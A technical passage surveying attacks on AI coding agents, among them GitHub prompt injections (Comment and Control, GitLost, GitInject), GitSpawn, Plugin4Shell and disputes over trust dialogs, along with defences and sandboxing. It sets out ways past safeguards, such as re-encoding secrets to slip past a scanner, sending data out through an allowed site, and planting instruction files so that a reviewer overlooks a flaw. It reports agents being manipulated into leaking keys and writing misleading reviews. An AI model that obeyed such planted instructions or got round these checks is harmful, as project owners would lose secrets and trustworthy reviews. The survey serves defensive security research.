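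Aonan Guan had found a similar problem before Aikido published its report. Guan made a first submission to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, and published the work on 15 April 2026 in a post that appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan had made three products leak secrets: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

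Intruders often direct hijacked machines from a "command and control" server. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control" because it needed no such server. The attacker put instructions in a pull request or an issue, and the agent delivered the stolen secrets on GitHub. Claude ran commands in a pull request's title and posted the project's keys as a security finding. Gemini published its key in a comment on an issue. Neither attack required any action by the victim. With Copilot, a developer first had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, but would not have seen the instructions, which were in a hidden comment.

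Copilot was the hardest target, because GitHub had added three protections that didn't depend on the model. It removed secrets from the environment of the commands that the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, and limited network access to an approved list of sites. All three failed:

- Commands could still read the secrets from other programs on the same machine.
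- The scanner recognised secrets only in their usual form, so a simple re-encoding hid them.
- GitHub itself was on the approved list, so the agent could send the data out in a pull request.

A stricter sandbox could have closed the first gap by preventing the agent's commands from inspecting other programs. The third gap is harder to close, since an agent that writes code for a GitHub project must be able to send its work there. Keeping secrets off the machine where the agent runs is safer.

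The vendors' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100 and blocked the program used in the demonstration. Guan points out that other programs can reveal the same data, and recommends allowing only the tools a job needs. Google paid $1,337. Guan told the trade publication SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue, then paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation.

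Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is awkward for a security reviewer, which people are likely to use on code they don't trust, though it would be reasonable for a tool that only reads changes by trusted colleagues. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation, but The Next Web found no public advisory or CVE number, so tools that alert developers to known vulnerabilities had no entry to match.

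In June, Microsoft (2026) described another flaw that could expose a workflow's secrets when Anthropic's main GitHub action read untrusted text. An agent manipulated by that text could read the key for Claude and other data on the runner. Anthropic had fixed the flaw on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* (2026).

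### July 2026: GitLost

These attacks targeted credentials, but an agent can also leak the contents of private projects. In *GitLost*, Levi (2026) tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that lets teams describe a workflow in plain language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out. Levi works for Noma, which sells security products for AI agents.

The workflow in the test started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue and replied with a public comment. It also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, and the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in the reply.

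GitHub had safeguards against this, but they relied at least partly on the model refusing. Levi tried different wordings and found that adding one word led the model to comply. The attacker needed no programming skill and no access to the organisation.

Both repositories belonged to the researchers, so no outsider's data leaked. The attack depended on the maintainers giving the agent access to private repositories. David C cites the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it processes, so an agent that answers public issues should be able to read only what the public can read. With that limit, Levi's issue could have produced an odd comment but no leak.

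### August 2026: the vendors' own projects

In most of the earlier cases, a project had given its agent too much access or opened it to too many people. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed that the vendors' defaults could also be unsafe. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole CI secrets from the vendors' own repositories while the agents were in their default configurations. Witts calls the shared weakness a "trust-handoff" failure, in which an attacker exploits trust decisions built into the agent's code.

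A single untrusted GitHub issue could start an attack, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*. SC Media reports that hidden instructions in an issue given to Claude Code could run code on the runner, expose tokens and allow changes to the repository. A later flaw in Claude Code let an attacker secretly send data out through requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Gemini CLI's flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The disclosed flaws include CVE-2026-54316 and CVE-2026-12537.

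A researcher carried out and reported these attacks, which took real secrets from real projects. Of the cases since December 2025 described here, only Clinejection is known to have reached ordinary users. Aikido, Guan and Levi used test credentials or projects under their own control. Criminals may also have exploited the other flaws, since an agent that posts a secret in a log or an edited comment may leave little for the victim to notice.

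### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

Each of these reports describes attacks that worked, and most cover one or two products. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run a set of attacks on several products under the same conditions. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub project, installs a workflow, submits the attacker's issue or pull request and waits for the agent to finish. It then checks the result, for instance whether a secret has appeared in a comment, and deletes the project.

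In some scenarios, the attacker wanted a reviewing agent to overlook a flaw. Ordinary software can't easily tell whether a review mentions the flaw, so a language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

The study covered eleven attack scenarios and five workflows. Two workflows used Anthropic's Claude, one for reviewing pull requests and one for sorting issues. The others used Cline, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers kept the published configurations except in Gemini's workflow, where they chose a trigger that gives secrets to jobs started by outsiders. Google documents this option with a security warning. In every workflow, the agent started without a maintainer's approval.

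Not every attack suited every workflow. The researchers counted 23 applicable pairings, of which 15 succeeded against at least one model:

| Attacker's goal | Successful pairings |
|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private projects | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 of 4 |

Every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity, but the attacks differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Stealing a credential can lead to a tampered release, as it did for Cline's users. The billing attack, which submits very long text to make the agent do expensive work, is more of a nuisance. With Claude Opus 4.7, it cost the owner up to $1.11 per pull request, so a hundred pull requests would cost at most $111.

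The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs for each attack and model always gave the same result. However, five failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 43%, and an attacker can submit more than five pull requests.

### Instruction files from people who haven't been trusted

The central finding is that a pull request can change the instructions given to the agent reviewing it. The workflow first copies the project onto the runner with the proposed change included. If the attacker has added or altered an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the harness loads the attacker's version as if it came from the project's owners. This happens before the agent looks at the change it is supposed to review.

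A stranger submits a pull request with instructions on how to review it, and the reviewing agent follows them. The attack works even if nobody accepts the pull request, whereas the Rules File Backdoor had no effect until a developer adopted the doctored file.

One test showed that a pull request can undermine a review without running a command or stealing anything. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw that could help an attacker guess a secret value. It also added a CLAUDE.md file that excluded the relevant kind of check from the review, on the pretext that another team was responsible for it. Claude commented on other matters but not on the flaw. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude found the flaw.

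Models were much better at resisting the same instructions in the text of a pull request or an issue. Six of the nine models refused every attempt to steal data or influence a review this way, but seven followed both instruction-file attacks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also rewrote each attack in ten ways. All the versions in an instruction file worked, and all those in the pull request's description failed.

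The difference comes from the harness. Vendors have trained models to be wary of instructions in a pull request, but a model has no reason to be wary of a file that the harness presents as the owner's guidance. Isbarov and colleagues note that Anthropic's action instructed the model to always follow CLAUDE.md. A model that ignored instruction files would lose a useful way to learn a project's real conventions.

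Newer models may resist these attacks better, but not reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while older models from the same companies followed the instructions in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, also followed both sets of instructions. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

GitHub's protection for pull requests from forks doesn't fully solve the problem either. GitHub designed it to stop a stranger's code from running with the project's secrets, but an instruction file contains only text, and the agent that acts on it already has whatever access the workflow gave it. The protection did matter for one attack, the theft of Gemini's key, which worked only because the workflow used the riskier trigger.

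The researchers also tried the two attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each site when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md. When the instructions were in the pull request's description, both attacks failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked in all five runs and the manipulated review in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face workflow didn't separate the description from trusted instructions, but they didn't confirm this.

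### What the simulators missed

Researchers often test agents with simulated tools, as InjecAgent and AgentDojo do, because this is cheaper and safer than attacking a real system. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 *attack channels*, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In the live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of the channels.

AgentDojo missed 10 of these 14 working attacks, or 71%. InjecAgent and a third simulator, ToolEmu, predicted that every channel would fail, so they missed all 14. They still agreed with the live results more often overall (80% against 74%), because AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 of the 55 channels that failed in reality.

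Most of the misses happened because the simulated machine had no file containing a GitHub token. On a real runner, the step that copies the project can leave such a file on the disk. When a model obeyed the attacker and looked for the token in the simulation, it found nothing, and the simulator recorded a failed attack. The false alarms happened because a real sandbox or network filter blocked something that the simulated one allowed.

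The platform's rules can also determine whether an attack works. In one attack, a model that was asked to repair a failed build moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked all five times from the project owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for. They dropped the attack from the study.

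With only 14 working channels, the rates are uncertain, and AgentDojo's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The three simulators weren't designed for CI, and someone could add the missing files and rules to them. But a team shouldn't take a clean result from a simulator as evidence that its own workflow is safe.

### Defences and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

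| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine the three defences above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
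| Combine all four defences above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes a one-line change and prevented no legitimate work. Any project that doesn't need the stored token should make this change, whether or not it uses an agent. The change doesn't protect other secrets, such as the key for the model.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the tested thefts, since each needed a shell command. It would also have blocked the first step in Clinejection. However, it blocked a legitimate task that needed the shell, and no tool restriction can stop a manipulated review, in which the agent fails to mention a flaw.

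Removing Markdown files (a common format for documentation and instruction files) stops this manipulation of reviews because the attacker's instructions never reach the agent, but the agent then can't review changes to documentation. The filter also has to cover every format that vendors' tools load. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another file format, and Anthropic's action supports tools written as program code. A Markdown filter would let both through, though the researchers didn't test them. A harness that always took its instructions from the main branch, and treated the contributor's version as ordinary text to review, would avoid most of the guesswork about which files to remove.

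The researchers recommend combining these three defences in projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. The two remaining attacks were the billing attack and an attempt to influence the review through the pull request's description.

Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, which was guaranteed because every attack in the test came from an outsider. Adding the other three defences blocked no more attacks and caused one more legitimate task to fail. They may still be worth having, since a trusted author's account can be stolen and a malicious instruction file may already be in the project. With the author filter, outside contributors get no automatic review, though their work probably needs it most.

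Letting the agent advise but not merge stopped none of the attacks, because the agent could still leak secrets or write a misleading review. The restriction does keep a manipulated agent from merging malicious code by itself. How much this helps depends on whether the maintainer reads the code or relies on the agent's review.

Maintainers can also require their approval before each run. GitHub then holds the job until someone has looked at the contribution. If they refuse, the agent never starts, so none of these attacks can happen. Once they approve, the agent has the same access and weaknesses as before. The researchers did not measure this option because it makes an automatic review wait for a person.

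Approval suits a small project with few outside contributions better than a busy one, where maintainers adopted an agent because they couldn't keep up. It takes less work than a full review, since maintainers mainly look for changes to instruction files and for text addressed to the agent. But a contributor can add such a file later, so maintainers have to check every new version. People who approve dozens of harmless runs are also likely to become careless, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts. For a public project, it makes sense to combine approval with restricted tools and as few secrets as possible, so that one careless approval doesn't give an attacker the means to publish a release.

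## 2026: project settings, plugins and web pages that ran code on developers' machines

On a developer's own machine, unlike on a CI runner, someone is there to refuse a dangerous action when the harness shows a trust dialog or approval prompt. Many of the flaws that researchers published in 2026 bypassed both checks because the harness or another program on the machine started the attacker's code without any decision by the model.

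Most of the 2025 attacks depended on the model following the attacker's instructions. In CurXecute, for example, injected text led the model to write a settings file, which Cursor then acted on. In many of the 2026 cases, the harmful setting was already in the project because the attacker had put it there. This is more reliable for the attacker because a model may refuse an instruction, and newer models refuse more often, while a given version of a harness treats the same file the same way every time.

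Attention shifted more gradually than the publication dates suggest. The security company Check Point reported its first Claude Code flaw to Anthropic in July 2025, two weeks after Aim Labs reported CurXecute, but didn't publish it until February 2026. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, published by the security company Sonar in April 2026, Nizry argues that discussion of agents concentrates on new risks such as prompt injection, although old flaws such as trusting a project's configuration files still apply.

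### Claude Code and its trust dialog

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project so that a team can share them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the two Check Point researchers found by investigating what such a file could do.

They first tested hooks, by giving a project a hook that would open the calculator at the start of a session. When they opened the project, the trust dialog mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another request before the hook ran. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog. Anthropic treated this as a security flaw, although the user had clicked "yes". Its fix, completed in August 2025, was a dialog with a stronger warning.

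The new dialog warned that the project's list of MCP servers could contain commands. But Claude Code also had settings that approved such servers in advance, and a project could use them to approve its own servers. In Check Point's test, the command ran before anyone could read the dialog and opened the calculator on top of it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in September 2025, and Claude Code now waits for the user's approval whatever the project's settings contain. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7. As of 5 November 2026, the vulnerability tracker OffSeq listed no known exploitation on *Caught in the Hook*, its page about the report.

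CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key, the secret Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer. A project's settings could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust dialog, so an attacker's server could collect it. None of the attacker's code ran on the developer's machine, but the theft could also harm colleagues. Anthropic lets customers group keys into workspaces with shared files, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave them full access to those files, despite a restriction on downloading them. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent nothing until the user accepts the dialog.

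Nizry recorded everything that Claude Code did before the dialog appeared. One of the programs it ran was Git, which could start another program named in the project's Git settings. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running the Git command that caused the problem. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the dialog, and that a different pair of settings could make one of them run code. Claude Code's own project settings could be used to run code in two more ways. Anthropic had fixed all of these flaws by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

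A project could also avoid the dialog. OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Claude Code 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 with a severity score of 7.7. Claude Code relied on a file that Git uses to link copies of a project to decide whether the user already trusted a folder, but didn't check its contents. A malicious project could therefore pass itself off as part of one the user had trusted earlier.

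These flaws are hard to eliminate because a harness must do some work before it can ask whether the user trusts a folder. It has to identify the current folder, load the user's preferences and decide whether to show the dialog at all, and each step may read something the project's author wrote. Anthropic fixed the flaws it learned of. The safest design would do as little as possible before the user answers, but developers keep adding features designed to start early.

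### GitSpawn: why a copied folder was more dangerous than a clone

In September 2026, similar flaws turned up in many agents at once. When a session begins, a harness usually uses Git to check which version of the project is open and which files have changed, then gives the model the results. One of Git's performance settings names a program that helps it find changed files. If the project's own Git settings name an attacker's program, Git runs it during this check.

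Manifold Security, which also found the startup fault in Cursor's command-line agent, reported eight flaws of this kind in seven agents and called them GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker's program ran as the user, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. This happened even in Codex, whose sandbox is on by default. The sandbox restricts commands the model proposes, but here the harness itself had started Git.

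The tools differed in when they ran the program. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it could run before the user accepted the trust dialog. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user had signed in, and in Grok Build, it ran when the user pressed the first key. In goose, it ran only after the user started a code review, but before goose contacted the model.

| Agent | Status of the flaw |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
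| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the command-line version; desktop versions also fixed |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Still open in 2.1.252 on 1 September |
| Hermes Agent | Still open in 0.21.0 on 1 September |
| Qwen Code | Still open in 0.22.3 on 1 September |
| Grok Build | Still open in 1.0.13 on 1 September |

Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (28 September 2026) still described the flaw in Claude Code's cloud review as unresolved and advised people to use version 2.1.265 or later. Manifold said it had found the pattern in more agents than it named, so products missing from the table may also have been vulnerable.

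The attack depended on the victim receiving a copy of the project folder, which includes the project's local settings. Git leaves these settings out of clones and later updates. A zip file, shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick can deliver the attacker's setting, and Git's ownership check normally doesn't catch it.

For this attack, a folder from someone the developer knew was more dangerous than an unknown address on the internet, although developers tend to worry more about the address. Suppose a web agency takes over an old site whose owner has never heard of Git. The owner sends a zip file that the previous developer left behind, and somebody at the agency opens it in a coding agent to find out how the site works. Digital Matters says agencies normally receive older sites this way. A Git setting on the agency's own machine wouldn't have protected it, because the project's settings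 override the user's.

Cloning a project does not protect against some related flaws. An attacker could exploit a flaw in how Claude Code handled linked copies of a project (CVE-2026-55607) only if the victim cloned a malicious repository. It affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162, and Anthropic fixed it in June. When Cursor loaded a project, the places it searched for the Git program included the project itself, so it could run a program that the project's author had supplied under that name (The Hacker News, 2026). The security firm Mindgard reported this flaw in December 2025, but Cursor had released neither a patch nor an advisory when Mindgard published the details seven months later.

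### An old flaw that came back

VS Code and the JetBrains editors had the same fault, and both fixed it in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusted the project. Anthropic dealt with the fault in Claude Code by changing the startup sequence in November 2025, but it came back, and Manifold found it in a version released on 25 June 2026.

A developer who blogs as paddo (2026) offers one explanation in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*. VS Code doesn't run Git until the user has decided whether to trust the project. According to paddo, Anthropic instead removes the dangerous settings each time Claude Code runs Git, so programmers have to remember to do the same in every new feature that uses Git. The cloud review command came after the earlier fix and lacked the full protection. OpenAI seems to have had a similar difficulty, since it published three CVEs on 1 September for three different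 Git settings that could run code in Codex.

VS Code's method is simpler and harder to get wrong, but it protects people only until they accept the dialog, after which Git applies the project's settings. Removing the settings also protects someone who has trusted a folder without knowing what its hidden files contain. An agent could reasonably do both, as long as all its features ran Git through one well-tested piece of code.

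Several groups found these flaws independently. Five of Manifold's reports came back as duplicates, including one that matched a report made the same day, and OpenAI credited three unrelated groups for its three CVEs. Attackers could presumably have found the flaws too. "Remote code execution" seems a fair term for GitSpawn, since an outsider's code runs on someone else's computer, but paddo disagrees because the victim has to receive a folder and point an agent at it. That requirement does make the attack better suited to chosen victims than to thousands of strangers.

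Unannounced fixes add to the problem. In Claude Code's release notes, paddo found no mention of Git or the trust dialog for version 2.0.34, 2.1.196 or any later release, so people who wait for a security reason to update would have seen none. In a non-interactive test on paddo's machine, version 2.1.259 no longer ran the program at startup.

### Code that ran during routine work

The Cursor flaw CVE-2026-26268 arose after the user had trusted a project and given the agent a task, when the agent ran Git commands itself. Novee Security showed that the agent's ordinary Git operations in a cloned malicious project could trigger Git features in the project that ran the attacker's code. Injected text could also lead the agent to write to Git settings that Cursor hadn't protected properly. The next time Git used those settings, it would start the attacker's program outside the sandbox. Cursor has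 patched the flaw.

Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at Novee, attributed the problem to how Git's features interact with an agent that runs Git by itself, not to a flaw in Cursor's core logic. That is fair about Git, since a person who runs Git in the same project takes a similar risk. It is less convincing for the settings that the agent could rewrite, because Cursor decided which files its sandbox would protect. Claude Code and Codex both make Git's hooks and settings read-only for sandboxed commands.

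In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that needed no malicious code in the project. The project contained an error, and while trying to fix it, Claude Code fetched harmful code from elsewhere and ran it. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists dangers including stolen credentials and *reverse shells*, in which the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker, who can then type commands on it.

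Unlike GitSpawn, this attack depends on what the model does, but it gives the model little sign of an attack. When a program fails because something is missing, developers normally follow the instructions for getting it, and they want an agent to do the same. A harmless project might stop with a message that a small component is missing and that a setup step will supply it, and the agent would carry out the step to get the program working. The attack is hard to detect because the attacker only has to change what that step delivers.

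A scan of the project before opening it would have found nothing, because the malicious code wasn't there yet. The attacker can also change the code after the scan, or serve something harmless to anyone who checks. Anthropic has no single faulty check to repair. A sandbox that allowed only known addresses might have blocked the download, unless the attacker kept the code on a site the developer had already allowed. An approval prompt would have helped only if the developer looked into where the setup step led, and someone eager to fix an error may not check.

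### Plugins that changed after review

A *plugin* is an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. It may contain hooks, connections to outside tools, or instructions for particular tasks. Users get plugins from *marketplaces*, catalogues that point to the projects where plugin authors keep their code.

Red Hat (2026), the Linux company, warned in August that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every part of it has the user's full permissions. It also warned that updates were not verified, so reinstalling a plugin would fetch whatever its author's project contained at that moment. An attacker who took over the project could change the plugin for everyone who installed it afterwards. AIR, a security company, says attackers could do this on a large scale. In earlier research, it counted 925 hijacked add-ons already in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

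The standard defence is *pinning*. Git gives each recorded state of a project, called a commit, a 40-character identifier that it calculates from the contents. If anyone alters the code, the identifier changes. Pinning is meant to work like this:

1. Someone reviews the plugin's code, and the marketplace records the identifier of the commit they reviewed.
2. The user's agent asks Git for the commit with that identifier.
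3. Git supplies the code, and the agent installs it.
4. If the author later changes the plugin, the agent continues to use the reviewed version until the marketplace approves a new one.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that this failed between the second and third steps in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the right commit but didn't check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's project could make the request return different code. The agent would install this code and still report the reviewed version, so neither the user nor the marketplace would see anything wrong.

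*Plugin4Shell*, an article for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), recommends that the agent check which commit it actually has after fetching the code, and stop if the identifier doesn't match the expected one. This takes about one line of code. Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault. It fetched the right commit but could then put other code on the disk. Comparing the identifiers as the final step would catch both faults.

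As of 21 September, the four vendors had responded very differently:

- Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179.
- OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0.
- Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot.
- Google didn't intend to fix Gemini CLI, because it was retiring the product.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) listed the same fixed versions of Claude Code and Codex on 6 October. Claude Code 2.1.193 came out on 25 June, so users who kept it up to date had been safe for at least twelve weeks before AIR published. People who still use Gemini CLI have to avoid plugins they don't control or switch to another agent.

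AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed. That is accurate, but the attacker first has to control the project behind a plugin the victim already uses, either by writing a useful plugin and waiting for people to adopt it or by taking over somebody else's. AIR's figures on hijacked add-ons suggest that this is practical, but AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agents' add-ons, so it benefits from showing that the public marketplaces are unsafe.

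The flaw harmed careful users most. A company that reviewed each plugin and pinned it had good reason to believe that the code couldn't change, while someone who always installs the latest version never had the protection of pinning. Marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem either. They could accept only plugins hosted on sites that block one version of the trick, but that would exclude sites the agents officially support, and it wouldn't have helped Gemini CLI users.

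Criminals have also started to alter agents' settings directly. Tenable examined the malware in a campaign by Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, PyPI (for Python) and other package registries. The worm stole credentials, then also searched the developer's home folder for the configuration files of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and other assistants, and rewrote them. The altered files could then influence the assistant whenever the developer opened a project. A trust dialog is a poor defence here because it covers the project's settings, while the altered settings are the user's own, which the agent would normally trust.

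### Web pages in built-in browsers

Several coding tools contain a browser that lets the agent open the website it is building, check whether it looks right and read documentation. In autumn 2026, researchers reported that flaws in the embedded browsers of five tools could let a web page run code on the developer's machine.

An ordinary browser keeps web pages away from the user's files and programs, because any page could be hostile. A coding tool, however, is built to edit files and run commands. To put a browser inside such a tool, the vendor has to connect the page to the software that runs commands, so that the agent can click buttons and read results. A mistake in that connection can let the page do things that the vendor meant only the agent or the user to do.

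An attacker can deliver a web page more easily than a project because the developer doesn't have to clone anything. An agent looking up an error message may open a page that nobody has chosen or checked, and a trust dialog about the project folder doesn't cover web pages. Vendors can reduce the danger by running the browser as a separate program with few privileges, as ordinary browsers do with individual pages, and by having the tool treat every message from a page as untrusted.

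### What a user accepts in the trust dialog

Vendors agreed that code shouldn't run before the user answers the trust dialog, and mostly fixed the flaws that allowed it. They disagreed with researchers about code that runs afterwards.

In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI showed that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line agents of Cursor and Copilot could each start helper programs named in a project's configuration files after the user accepted a single dialog. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that the dialog's default answer was "yes" in most cases, so pressing one key was enough. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* adds that on CI runners the code could run without any keypress.

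Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. It argued that a user who confirms that they trust a folder has consented to everything in the project's configuration, so the boundary is working as designed when code runs afterwards. The VS Code team member who blamed users' trust decisions in February made much the same argument, as did Google when it left two sandbox escapes in Antigravity unpatched.

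There is a good case for this position. Project settings are supposed to start programs, and a team that shares a hook for formatting code wants it to work for everyone. Software can't distinguish a useful hook from a malicious one by its author. A user who builds or tests the project will run its author's code anyway, so blocking only the configuration files would often just delay the attack. Asking about each program separately would bring back the many small prompts that VS Code abandoned in 2021.

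The researchers reply that nobody can consent to something they haven't been told about. Adversa found that Claude Code's dialog gave users less information than the others did. Gemini CLI's dialog listed the programs that would start and let the user allow or refuse each MCP server. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers think of configuration files as descriptions of a project rather than as code, and seldom review them as carefully. A developer could read every source file before accepting the dialog and still miss the line in a configuration file that started a program.

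Anthropic's history weakens its argument. In August 2025, it accepted Check Point's report about a hook that ran after the user clicked "yes", published an advisory and made the warning more explicit. Adversa says a later version of the dialog was less informative. If unclear wording was a flaw in 2025, less informative wording seems to be one in 2026 too. The argument that the user consented is also weak when a tool preselects "yes", because a person in a hurry will accept without forming any opinion about the project.

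How a vendor labels a report affects what users learn. xAI, which makes Grok Build, had marked an earlier report of its GitSpawn flaw as "informative", meaning useful to know but not a vulnerability. It then closed Manifold's report as a duplicate, and the flaw was still there in September. xAI's decision was harder to defend than Anthropic's, because the program ran at the first keystroke, before the user could make a considered choice. According to paddo, Anthropic used the same label in August for Rehberger's report on how to defeat Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic reasoned that auto mode is a convenience and not a security boundary.

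A vendor is entitled to define its security boundaries narrowly, but users need to know where they are. In Claude Code, accepting the dialog counts as consent to whatever the project starts, and the vendor officially treats the classifier that reviews most later actions as a convenience, not a security boundary. The only remaining boundary is the sandbox, which is off by default and doesn't cover hooks or local MCP servers. Many people who accept the dialog probably think they have more protection from a stranger's project than this.

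Later prompts can also be misleading. In July, Wiz reported that approval prompts in six assistants could name the wrong file, a problem it called GhostApproval. Even an attentive user might approve an edit to one file while the assistant changed another.

Anthropic is right that trusting a project has to have some effect, and that no dialog can make malicious code safe to run. But the dialog would support consent much better if it named the programs that would start, had "no" as the default and appeared again when the project's settings changed. Gemini CLI's list of servers shows that a harness can get this information in time to show it. Users also need a useful way to refuse. VS Code's Restricted Mode is one, but agents don't work there, and people increasingly want an agent to explain what an unfamiliar project does. That agent has to run somewhere that mistakenly trusting the project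 can do little harm.

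## 2026: virtual machines for coding agents

When a coding agent opens a stranger's project, the stranger's code may run before any trust dialog or sandbox takes effect. A developer can limit the damage by running the whole agent, including its harness, inside a virtual machine. An attacker's program that starts there runs on a nearly empty system that doesn't contain the developer's keys or other projects.

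In 2025, developers mostly had to build their own virtual machines for coding agents. On 30 January 2026, Docker, the company that popularised containers, made this much easier by releasing a version of Docker Sandboxes that gives each agent its own *microVM*. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and expose little to attack.

### Why the harness moves too

GitSpawn got past the agents' built-in sandboxes because the harness itself started the attacker's program. If the harness runs inside a virtual machine, the program can still run, but only inside that virtual machine. The same is true of a malicious hook or plugin. The main advantage of this setup is that it limits the damage even from flaws that nobody has found yet.

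If the web agency receives an old site as a zip file, unpacks it in a virtual machine and starts the coding agent there, a malicious Git setting can damage that copy of the site and misuse any credentials and network access the machine has, but it can't read the files of the agency's other clients. The agency loses this protection if someone first opens the folder on the host with a tool that has the flaw.

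The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran as an ordinary user inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside the machine could exempt it from that isolation. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a user's careless approval can let a command run outside it.

But Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop back outside the virtual machine, so that Claude could help diagnose the failure, and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. That is a good argument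 about commands the model proposes, but a harness flaw like GitSpawn would again run code on the user's machine.

### What an attacker would have to break

Containers start fast because they share the host's kernel instead of booting a second system. But this sharing also lets an attacker who finds a suitable flaw in the kernel take over the host, and the University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* points out that this has happened.

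The main limitation of isolating coding agents in containers is that developers also use containers in their work, for example to run a test database, so the agent has to start some of its own. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that starting containers inside a container requires elevated privileges, which weaken the isolation. The alternative is to connect the agent to the host's Docker engine, the program that builds and runs containers, but this gives the agent control of the developer's other containers.

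*gVisor* adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When software in the container requests a file or a network connection, gVisor handles the request itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. To escape the container, an attacker has to break gVisor and then exploit a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can reach. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website.

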